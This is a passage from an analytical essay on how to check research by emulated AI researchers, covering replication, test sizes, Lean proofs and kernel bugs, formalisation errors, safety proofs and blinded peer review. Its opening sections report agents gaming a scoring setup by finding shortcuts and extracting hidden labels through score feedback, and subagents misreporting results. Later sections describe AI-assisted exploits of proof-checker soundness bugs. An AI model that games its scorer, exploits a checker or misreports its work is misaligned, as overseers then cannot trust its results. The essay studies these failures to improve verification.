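An earlier Anthropic project shows how a withheld test can fail. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The problem stands in for humans supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The researchers measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered, which is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. Two of them spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23, while nine agents reached 0.97 in five days.

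The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often the correct one. In programming, they worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which models tended to be right, or ran the code to see whether it worked. They extracted some correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had predicted none of this, and when they patched the setup, the agents found new tricks.

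Wen and colleagues had a second test set, from a different distribution, that might have exposed the shortcuts. It did not expose them in mathematics and programming, because the shortcuts also worked on the second set. The programming test, for example, used harder problems from the same source, which presumably had the same exploitable patterns. Harder problems do not expose a flaw that comes from how the dataset was built.

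Wen and colleagues searched for methods on one task, judging which of two chat replies people preferred, and then tried two of those methods on mathematics and programming. The best method worked on both, and the other worked only on mathematics. They also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, where it gained half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that they measured the model's preferences too crudely. They may be right, but this is Duhem's problem again, because the result would have been the same if the method did not work at that scale.

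In both Anthropic projects, the agents received a score showing how well they were doing. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents no such score in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, and asked researchers who had written the original papers to review the result as if for a leading conference. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the input to a model for tabular data no longer resembles its training data.

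The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, mainly because of the agents' choice of experiments and the conclusions they drew. The agents had tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them after weak results. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

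Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their experiments in the final papers. Subordinate agents misreported results five times, and the lead agent caught all five. So the measured results seem to have been mostly sound, while the conclusions were not. The same was true of Joan's draft after the second copy had corrected it.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers had already answered the same questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But a rerun of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems, including experiments too small to support their conclusions. An emulation of an excellent researcher might choose its experiments much better than these agents did,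 but it would also make the same poor choices she would.

### Other analysts and new data

Handing the analysis to somebody else replaces Joan's choices with that person's. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees are more likely to show red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' estimates of the odds ratio, which is 1 if skin tone makes no difference, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables.

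Many readers took this as evidence against the social sciences in general. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed the data and argued that much of the spread arose because the teams had interpreted the question differently. That seems plausible, and it is a reason to state the prediction precisely before giving it to a tester.

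A larger project gives a better idea of how much analysts usually differ. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five people independently reanalysed one claim from each of 100 published studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original study within a narrow margin, but 74% reached the same conclusion. 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. One outside analyst is therefore a useful check on whether Joan's data support her conclusion, but a disagreement doesn't necessarily mean she is wrong.

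Detecting that a result was a fluke of the original sample requires new data, which reanalysis does not provide. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a significant result, compared with 36% of the replications. The effects in the replications were on average half as large as in the originals.

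The newest results are similar. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covers 274 claims from 164 papers. Counting each paper equally, 49% replicated, meaning that the new result was significant and in the original direction. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. This does not mean that half of the papers were wrong, since the replication rate ranged from 29% to 75% across thirteen definitions of success. Some decline in the correlations is also expected when researchers replicate only positive findings, because luck will have helped some of those. Machine-learning results may replicate at a different rate, but in these studies, results that had passed peer review often looked weaker when somebody else tried again.

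A replicator also has to decide which features of the original study matter. *Investigating the replicability* gives the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, depending on what the original claim was about. Joan's copies would similarly have to decide whether to keep her grader, and they probably would.

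### The price of certainty

How many trials a test needs depends mostly on how small a difference it has to detect. To compare two failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the approximate number of trials in each group is

*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The factor 7.85 is for a two-sided test at the 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Joan's improvement from 62% to 81% is large enough to detect with about 85 questions per group. Telling a failure rate of 4% from 6% takes about 1,860 trials per group, and telling 4% from 5% takes about 6,740.

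Rare failures are even harder to rule out. If a system fails with probability *p*, the chance that it completes *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Ruling out a given *p* with 95% confidence requires that chance to be at most 5%, which takes about 3/*p* trials. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A tester who plans to tolerate one failure needs about 47,000.

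The tests of general ability in the Anthropic study were too small to reliably detect moderate drops in score. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if it clearly lowered the model's score on any of three general benchmarks, each with 200 or 300 questions. At that size, the rule could miss any drop smaller than about 11 to 13 percentage points. On the benchmark for following instructions, scores fell for all ten reported methods, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each method passed because its drop was within the margin of error. But ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be due to chance, so the training probably did make the models somewhat worse at following instructions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that passing rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged.

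These formulas assume that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of real use. Thirty thousand rewordings of a hundred scenarios provide much less evidence than thirty thousand different scenarios. Ten thousand answers from one trained model can establish how that model behaves, but testing a claim about the training method requires training several models, each of which counts as one trial. Chen and colleagues trained three models for each human idea, varying only the random starting point.

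Whether this is affordable depends on the price of a trial. Running 30,000 trials costs $300 at one cent per answer, but $150,000 at $5 per longer task. If each trial lasts a day, they also take 30,000 machine-days. Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder failures to appear only in work that lasts for days.

None of the three studies of research agents reported the cost of an independent replication, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, compared with about $4 an hour for an agent's use of the language model. Wen and colleagues spent about $18,000 on 800 agent-hours, or $22 an hour including computing. Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent $3,000 for the language model over six days, which did not cover the hundreds of hours of graphics-processor time the experiments used.

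If a person needed two working weeks to reproduce one of the small-model results, their time would cost $12,000 at $150 an hour. Computing would add little, since three training runs take about an hour and a half. An agent working the same 80 hours at Wen and colleagues' rate would cost about $1,800. For a result on a large model, the computing could easily cost more than the staff. In either case, a laboratory that produces thousands of results a week can afford to replicate only a few of them independently, and copies of Joan should not choose which ones.

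### What experiments can settle

Experiments work best for checking measured results, because an outsider can repeat the measurement. They are less useful for checking derivations. A simulation can find a case in which the premises hold and the conclusion is false, but a thousand cases without a counterexample do not prove that the conclusion follows.

When a claim extrapolates from tested conditions, an experiment can test conditions closer to the ones that matter. Testing on models of several sizes is better than testing on one, because it can show whether a gain shrinks steadily with size, which would be a warning. But a method that works on a model 4.7 times larger may still fail on one a hundred times larger, and copies of Joan would judge whether that difference in size matters the same way she does.

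Interpretations are harder to test. An experiment can rule out a rival explanation once somebody has thought of it, as the outsider did with hedging, but an emulated researcher's copies all tend to overlook the same rivals. Experiments help even less with choosing a question. They can show that a project succeeded, but not what another project would have achieved with the same effort.

Nobody can run the decisive experiment for some of the most important claims in alignment. Researchers cannot, for example, give an AI system a real opportunity to seize power to see whether it takes it. A note that Bowkis and colleagues cite calls such tasks "unsafe to verify" and suggests that they may make alignment research harder to automate than capabilities research. A simulated opportunity is safer, but the result then depends on the assumption that the system behaves the same way when it can tell that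 the opportunity is fake. Other claims concern systems that do not exist yet. A laboratory can test today's models and argue that future ones will be similar, but that argument needs a different kind of check.

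## Machine-checked proofs

A proof checker is a program that reads a proof in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows by fixed rules of logic. It can test the steps from premises to conclusion in an argument that future models will behave like today's. But somebody first has to translate the argument into the formal language, and the program cannot test whether the translation means what the author intended.

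### From a claim to a checked proof

Lean is a programming language that can also express mathematical statements and proofs. The derivation from Joan's project is well suited to it. Its conclusion is that if the grader mislabels at most 5% of answers in each test, the share of answers that actually meet the grader's rule rose by at least 9 percentage points.

The first step is to turn this informal claim into a formal statement. Let *x* and *y* be the true shares before and after training, in percent, where the grader reported 62 and 81. In Lean, using its main mathematical library, one could write:

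```lean
theorem true_rise (x y : ℝ)
    (h₁ : x ≤ 62 + 5) (h₂ : 81 - 5 ≤ y) :
    9 ≤ y - x := by
  linarith
```

The first line introduces two real numbers, the second gives two premises, and the third gives the conclusion. `linarith` is a tactic, a program that searches for a certain kind of proof, here one that combines linear inequalities. An AI model or a patient person could do the same job.

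The tactic only produces a candidate proof with every step spelled out. A much smaller program, the kernel, checks that proof, so nobody has to trust the tactic. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The kernel works out the proof's type and rejects the proof if that type doesn't match the statement, much as a compiler rejects a program that multiplies a number by a word.

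The theorem doesn't refer to models, graders or honesty, and *x* and *y* could stand for other quantities, such as prices. The premises link the theorem to Joan's experiment, and the kernel accepts them without checking whether they are true.

### What one still has to trust

Anyone who relies on a Lean proof relies on the kernel, the axioms, the definitions and the statement. There could be a bug in the kernel, the compiler that built it or the computer that runs it. Checking the proof with a second kernel, written by other programmers, reduces this risk.

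Axioms are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard ones, but an author can add more, or write `sorry`, which makes Lean accept an unproved statement with a warning. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on and shows whether it relies on `sorry`, so this check takes seconds.

Definitions take longer to check. Suppose a laboratory decides that a system passes a safety test if its failure rate is at most 1%:

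```lean
def passes (failures trials : ℕ) : Prop :=
  (failures : ℚ) / trials ≤ 1 / 100

theorem untested_passes (failures : ℕ) :
    passes failures 0 := by
  norm_num [passes]
```

Division in Lean has to return a number for every input, and by convention anything divided by zero is zero. Mathematicians accept this because the theorems it matters for assume that the denominator is not zero. In this case, the convention means that a system nobody has tested passes. The proof is valid, and the definition looks fine to a reader who assumes ordinary arithmetic.

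The statement itself can also be empty, most simply because its premises contradict each other:

```lean
theorem never_deceives (deceives : Prop) (score : ℝ)
    (h₁ : 90 ≤ score) (h₂ : score ≤ 81) :
    ¬ deceives := by
  exfalso
  linarith
```

No score is both at least 90 and at most 81, and anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would also accept the opposite conclusion from the same premises. The contradiction is obvious in two lines, but less so when a theorem has thirty premises spread over several files. A good precaution is to require a second proof that some example satisfies all the premises.

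That precaution would not catch Joan's blind spot. A copy of her who had to define an honest answer would probably write that an answer is honest if the grader marks it as honest. This definition is consistent and examples satisfy it, but every theorem that follows from it is about the grader. Joan's judgement therefore still affects the result, because her copy writes the statement that the checker verifies.

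### Where the errors were in verified work

In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze published a blog post, *Liquid tensor experiment*, asking for help with a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. He wrote that it might be his most important theorem so far, but that he still had small doubts about the proof. A group under Johan Commelin formalised the part that worried him in about six months and the whole theorem by July 2022. The proof was right apart from small imprecisions. The theorem's statement depends on many layers of recent definitions, which are now the first place to look for an error, so the group also published formal examples to show that the definitions behave as mathematicians expect.

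The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on long computer calculations. After years of work, the referees said they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all of it. Hales then started Flyspeck, a project to formalise the proof, which finished in 2014. During the project, he and his colleagues published a list of errors in the original text, none of which invalidated the theorem.

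*A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2017) describes a result checked in separate runs using two systems, HOL Light and Isabelle. The main proof, in HOL Light, has as its two large premises a collection of inequalities, which separate runs verified in about 5,000 processor-hours, and a classification of graphs, which came from Isabelle. Nobody has found a mistake in how these parts fit together, but a sceptic would have to check this.

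Software adds a further difficulty because programs run on physical machines. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of C, meets its specification. Testing had found 16 defects in the code, and the proof effort found another 144. But they had to assume that the compiler, the hardware, some assembly code and the start-up code were correct. Later work removed the compiler from that list for some versions.

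CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program does. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested it against ordinary compilers. They generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and looked for differing results. Over three years they reported more than 325 compiler bugs. They found none in CompCert's middle stages of compilation, despite about six processor-years of trying, while every other compiler they tested had bugs in those stages.

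CompCert did have bugs elsewhere. Some were in its front end, which had no proof at the time. Others arose because the formal model of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert could therefore produce invalid instructions, which the assembler caught.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for similar gaps in three verified distributed systems, which are programs that run on several computers at once. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* reports 16 bugs. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None were in the protocols that the proofs covered, but some could still crash servers or produce wrong results.

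A developer can narrow the gap by writing the program in the proof assistant's own language, as a reader suggests in a discussion of *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*. Nobody then has to build a separate formal model of the code, but the compiler and the specification can still be wrong.

A soundness bug lets a theorem prover accept a false statement. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, said in a mailing-list exchange with Schmalz, Kumar and colleagues that he had never seen such a bug spoil a piece of work, but had often seen unrealistic models, wrong axioms and proofs of irrelevant properties do so.

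### Faults in Lean's kernel

Paulson's experience was with people who were trying to prove true statements. AI systems have since become good at finding inputs that make a checker accept false ones. On 22 July 2026, the release notes of Lean (2026) described a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug mattered little in practice, because exploiting it required running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already cheat in simpler ways.

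A worse bug came to light after 25 July, when Ramana Kumar published an apparent AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers' explanation. Lean lets users define new types of object, and the kernel skipped a check on one part of certain definitions. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers had a fix an hour after his report.

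The bug worked even against comparator, the tool that Lean recommends for checking proofs from untrusted sources. A second kernel did not help at first, because Kumar's file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language. Nanoda did not have the original bug, but it had an unrelated one, and the file exploited both. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the original bug because its developers had carried over that part of the official kernel.

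Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. In this case a single file exploited two different faults, so independently written checkers can fail on the same input, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. The developers still recommend a second kernel, because an attacker then needs a bug in both kernels at once.

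Lean's release of 10 August fixed five confirmed soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five could let a false proof past comparator unless an outside checker also ran. Eleven days later Lean fixed three more, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using the company's internal models. Nanoda also accepted the false proof for one of these. Exploiting another required at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, because it involved overflowing a counter.

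All three of Selsam's bugs required a deliberately constructed input, and Lean's developers point out that they matter only for proofs from an untrusted source. Whether an emulated researcher is such a source depends on how a laboratory trains and rewards it. Joan would not forge a proof, but a system rewarded whenever the kernel accepts its output might learn to do so, just as the agents of Wen and colleagues learned to extract correct labels from the program that scored them. The laboratory should at least run current versions of two unrelated kernels.

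### Wrongly formalised statements

Translation errors are far more common than kernel bugs. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports that a model translated 25.3% of a set of competition problems perfectly into Isabelle. By 2025 some published translation systems reported 97% accuracy on miniF2F, a standard collection of such problems, while the best provers solved 69% of the formal versions.

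Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) tested the two stages together in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*. Their test imitated a mathematics olympiad, where an AI system would have to read each problem in English, formalise it and prove it. If the published rates were accurate and the stages failed independently, about 67% of problems should have passed both. The best result was about 36%. They traced much of the loss to miniF2F itself, where the formal and informal statements disagreed for more than half of the problems. Some disagreements only made a problem easier, while others turned it into a different problem. After they corrected miniF2F, the best result was 70%.

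These were competition problems in well-known areas of mathematics, and newer models are probably better at translating them. An alignment theorem seems harder to translate because it would need definitions that no library contains. No one appears to have measured the rate for such statements.

A high score for writing proofs doesn't show whether a system can formally state what a mathematician meant. People translated the olympiad problems into formal language before AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, solved them in 2024. Lean's public leaderboard, where Axiom Prover led in September 2026 with 264 problems solved, also supplies the formal statements. A solution counts if it passes the program comparator, so nobody has to judge whether it says what a mathematician meant.

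The best-known mistranslation in 2026 concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow can break down in finite time, and published a 166-page paper with a Lean version. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), from a team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge, reports that the Lean code often imposes stronger conditions on the derivatives of functions than the corresponding results in OpenAI's paper do, as in the estimate in Lemma 8.6. The Lean proof therefore does not guarantee that the written one is correct.

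This is a different failure from a wrong theorem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Readers can probably rely on the Lean version to tell whether the theorem is true, but not to justify using the paper's Lemma 8.6 elsewhere. Joan's copies would mostly build on one another's written lemmas, so they would need each lemma checked in the form they use.

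Suppose that 5% of a laboratory's formal statements are wrong and that kernel bugs let through one false proof in 100,000. These numbers are invented, but 5% is low compared with the rates above. Adding a third or fourth kernel would then remove almost none of the errors, and the laboratory would do better to pay someone who thinks differently from Joan to read the definitions.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

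In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi quotes the company as saying that the model that found the arguments also formalised them all in Lean. Two months later OpenAI released far more work than it had formalised.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned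 that some of the unformalised results could be wrong.

Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the papers. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, repairing some proofs and changing some claims and hypotheses. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it, while Infobae cites a report in Scientific American that credits outside experts.

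A kernel always catches mistakes such as sign errors, provided that somebody has formalised the argument. Otherwise, an error in one derivation can spread through work that builds on it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious ones, and worries mainly about the proofs without a Lean version.

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a leading advocate of Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven of interest and only one with a formal proof. A kernel would not have distinguished the interesting manuscripts from the rest. Other mathematicians complained that they could not follow papers on problems they knew well. A correct proof that nobody understands can settle a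 question, but it does little to help someone judge whether the definitions were sensible.

### What formalisation costs

In 2005 Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a working week. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, assumes that a page of research takes twenty times as long. At that rate, OpenAI's paper would have required 132,800 hours (166 pages × 40 hours × 20). The company's model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Cook concludes that the time required has fallen by four orders of magnitude.

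That is probably too generous. It compares hours of human labour with hours on a clock, and many machines may have been running at once. The factor of twenty is also a guess. A reader of Cook's post estimated, without giving a source, that the computing cost one or two million dollars, or about $6,000 to $12,000 a page, and that this would buy 10,000 hours of a mathematician's time. If the figure is right, formalisation became about thirteen times cheaper than on Cook's estimate, and the main gain was that it took a day instead of decades.

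Verifying software was also laborious. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, including the development of tools and methods, or roughly half a working day for each line of C. Current models would surely reduce that work, but the Navier–Stokes figures don't show by how much.

Proofs are now cheap enough for a laboratory to have AI systems formalise many of the derivations that Joan's copies write, so the scarce resource is people's time to read the statements and definitions. The number of these grows with the number of theorems, but there is less to read when many theorems share a few definitions, because a reader has to approve each definition only once.

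### Which alignment claims one can state formally

Formal statements come most easily for claims about programs and about mathematical models. The examples below run from the easiest to the hardest.

| Claim | Formal statement | What a proof would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The software around an AI agent opens connections to one approved server only | A property of the code | Hardware faults, and what the approved server passes on |
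| A small image classifier gives the same answer for every picture within a set distance of this one | A property of the network's weights | Whether the pictures that matter lie within that distance |
| An honest AI system can win a debate before a judge of limited ability | A theorem about a mathematical model of the judge | Whether real judges fit the model |
| A trained model never deceives its users | None until somebody defines deception | Whether the definition captures what people worry about |
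| A training method will work on a model a hundred times larger | Easy to write down, but no accepted premises imply it | Almost everything |

A real example comes from debate, a proposal for supervising capable AI systems in which two of them argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved that, under stated conditions, an honest debater can lead the judge to the right answer even when a full answer would require a very large number of human judgements and the judge makes only a few of them. Irving has since formalised a version of this result in Lean.

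The theorem defines the right answer as the one that all the human judgements together would produce. If the human is Joan, it guarantees the conclusion she would reach with much more time. It does not guarantee that her judgements are correct, and her blind spot would affect the full calculation as much as the short debate. So even with a checked proof, the result can depend on the emulated person's judgement, which the check was meant to avoid relying on.

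### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers hope to go well beyond proving theorems about AI systems and prove that the systems are safe in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components for doing this. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Anyone could check that proof without trusting the system or its developer.

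Max Tegmark, one of the proposal's co-authors, gives a small example in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. His group trained a neural network to add numbers and had a program extract the learned algorithm as Python code. They then proved in the verification language Dafny that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. One could deploy the extracted program instead of the network. Addition, however, has a precise specification, and the proof requires almost no assumptions about the physical world.

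Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about symbols, whereas the threats are physical. He points to the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool on its onboard software, but nobody proved that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and he cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

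He also doubts that anyone can build the world models. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body, which has some 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. Even a good model would need data on the starting conditions, and researchers at Google produced 1.4 petabytes by mapping a millionth of one brain. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by another critic, estimates that the biology alone would take roughly a thousand years of progress.

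Dickson's last objection would hold even with a perfect model. A buyer who receives a machine and a proof about its design still has to confirm that the machine matches the design and has no back door or faulty part. Someone using a chatbot on somebody else's server cannot inspect anything.

A critical reply to Dickson argues that he attacks a more ambitious proposal than the one actually made. It lists narrower goals, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and chips that stop working outside a given area. None of these requires a simulated human body. Dickson also writes as if the programme needed a failure rate of zero, although the passage he quotes from Dalrymple and colleagues requires only that risk remain "below a conservatively specified bound".

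The reply is right about the synthesiser, but the narrower guarantee depends on the list of pathogens, and a dangerous sequence that the people compiling the list did not think of will pass. Chip designers already use proof in this limited way. They prove that small parts of a chip, such as the division circuit, are correct and test the whole chip with random inputs. Such proofs are worthwhile, but they fall far short of guaranteeing what an AI system will do to the world.

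Dickson also argued that AI would not help much before it was superhuman. He granted that it could help with the proving, which has since become much easier, but he expected modelling and specification to remain difficult. The record so far supports that expectation. If copies of Joan wrote the world model, it would leave out whatever she leaves out, and the verifier would prove the system safe in a world without those things.

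### What proofs can settle

A machine-checked proof is close to a complete check on a derivation. Once the formal statement is right and two current kernels have accepted the proof, a wrong step is so unlikely that almost any other concern deserves attention first.

A proof can also confirm the arithmetic behind a measured result, but not that anyone ran the experiment or read the right column of data. For an extrapolation, it can show that a method works on larger models if some quantity shrinks at a given rate. Experimenters then know which quantity to measure, since the proof doesn't establish that it shrinks at that rate.

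Formalisation can help a little with interpretation, because it forces the author to write down a definition that might otherwise stay vague. Joan can switch from "marked honest" to "honest" within a sentence of prose, but in Lean she has to equate the two on a separate line, where a reader who doesn't share her blind spot has a good chance of noticing the switch.

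## Review by living people with different training

Only a reader who wouldn't equate "honest" with "marked honest" is likely to notice that Joan has done so. The obvious candidates are living researchers who trained elsewhere. Unlike a benchmark or a proof checker, they can ask whether the benchmark measures the right thing and whether the definition makes sense. But they are slow, miss many errors, and may go easy on an author they admire.

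In careful human review, an organiser chooses the reviewers, hides the author's identity, collects a written judgement from each reviewer before they discuss the work, and then settles their disagreements. Each step matters more than usual when the author is an imitation of a respected person.

### Choosing the reviewers

A laboratory would emulate Joan because people in her field trust her judgement. Many of the people best qualified to review her work are therefore her former students and co-authors, who learned from her what a good experiment looks like. A former student who has used her honesty benchmark for five years is unlikely to question it. The organiser should exclude such people and choose reviewers with different training, such as a psychologist who studies whether tests measure what they are meant to measure. These reviewers will misunderstand more and raise more false alarms,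 so the panel also needs someone who knows the methods well.

Copies of Joan should not suggest reviewers for their own work. When medical journals compared reviewers suggested by authors with reviewers chosen by editors, the reports were about equally good, but the reviewers suggested by authors recommended publication more often.

Credentials are also a poor guide to who will review well. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) covered 306 reviewers for a medical journal, who wrote 2,856 reviews in four years. Neither academic rank, formal training in statistics or critical appraisal, nor experience of leading a funded project predicted which reviews the editors would rate highly. Editors' ratings may not reflect how many errors a reviewer finds, but the result suggests testing reviewers on deliberately planted errors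 instead of relying on their CVs.

### Hiding the author

The clearest evidence that reviewers defer to famous authors comes from an experiment by Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), reported in *Nobel and novice*. They submitted a paper to a real journal for review. It was written by Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua, his little-known former student. They invited some 3,300 researchers to review it, according to the news report *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper’s author is famous*. Of the reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only Inoua's. The text was the same each time, though the experiment doesn't show which verdict it deserved. Huber and colleagues call hiding the identities of authors and reviewers from one another a minimum requirement for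 unbiased review.

Removing the name may not be enough. In *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* (1990), a trial with 127 manuscripts at another medical journal, blinding worked for only 73% of reviewers. Reviewers would recognise Joan more easily than most authors, because her copies imitate her style, cite her papers and use her benchmark. An organiser could have an unrelated AI model rewrite the drafts in neutral prose, though somebody would have to check that the rewriting had not changed any claims. Mixing the drafts with papers by other people would also help.

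Reviewers should not learn that the author is a machine either. Some would trust an emulated Joan as much as they trust the real Joan, while others would object to anything an AI system wrote.

### Writing first and talking later

Once reviewers confer, their opinions are no longer independent. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of twelve, to estimate quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. The students estimated each quantity five times, and between rounds they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates, or nothing. Those who saw other people's estimates gave more similar answers and became more confident, but the group's collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The true value also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's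 range, which made the range a less reliable guide for an observer.

*The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014) seems to contradict this. Students made private estimates, discussed each question online for 90 seconds in groups of eight to ten, and then estimated again. The second estimates were significantly more accurate for three quarters of the questions.

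The two results are easier to reconcile than they look, because Gürçay and colleagues' comparison concerns individual estimates. For squared errors,

collective error = average individual error − diversity,

where the collective error is that of the group's average and diversity is the variance of the estimates. Suppose the true value is 70 and two people guess 60 and 100. Their squared errors are 100 and 900, which average 500. The diversity is 400, and the error of their joint guess of 80 is 100. If they compare notes and both settle on 80, the average individual error falls from 500 to 100. Each of them now has an estimate as good as the joint one, but anyone who was already averaging their guesses has gained nothing and can no longer see that they disagreed.

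Discussion can still add information when people exchange reasons, as Gürçay and colleagues' students did. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. Whether influence helped depended on the combination of how concentrated it was in a few people and how the initial estimates were distributed. A panel that defers to Joan gives her nearly all the influence, which is acceptable when she is right.

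Each reviewer should therefore submit a written report before seeing anyone else's. In the Delphi method, which Gürçay and colleagues describe, a moderator then circulates the judgements and reasons without names, the members revise their own, and the process repeats until they agree. That suits numerical estimates better than objections to a paper. If nine reviewers approve and the tenth points out that the grader rewards hedging, averaging their opinions would discard the only useful one. Each objection should instead get a written answer, and someone who is neither a copy of Joan nor a friend of hers should decide whether the answer is adequate. When that person can't decide, the objection can go back to the experimenters as a prediction to test.

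### How many planted errors reviewers find

Medical journals have measured how much reviewers miss by sending them papers with seeded errors.

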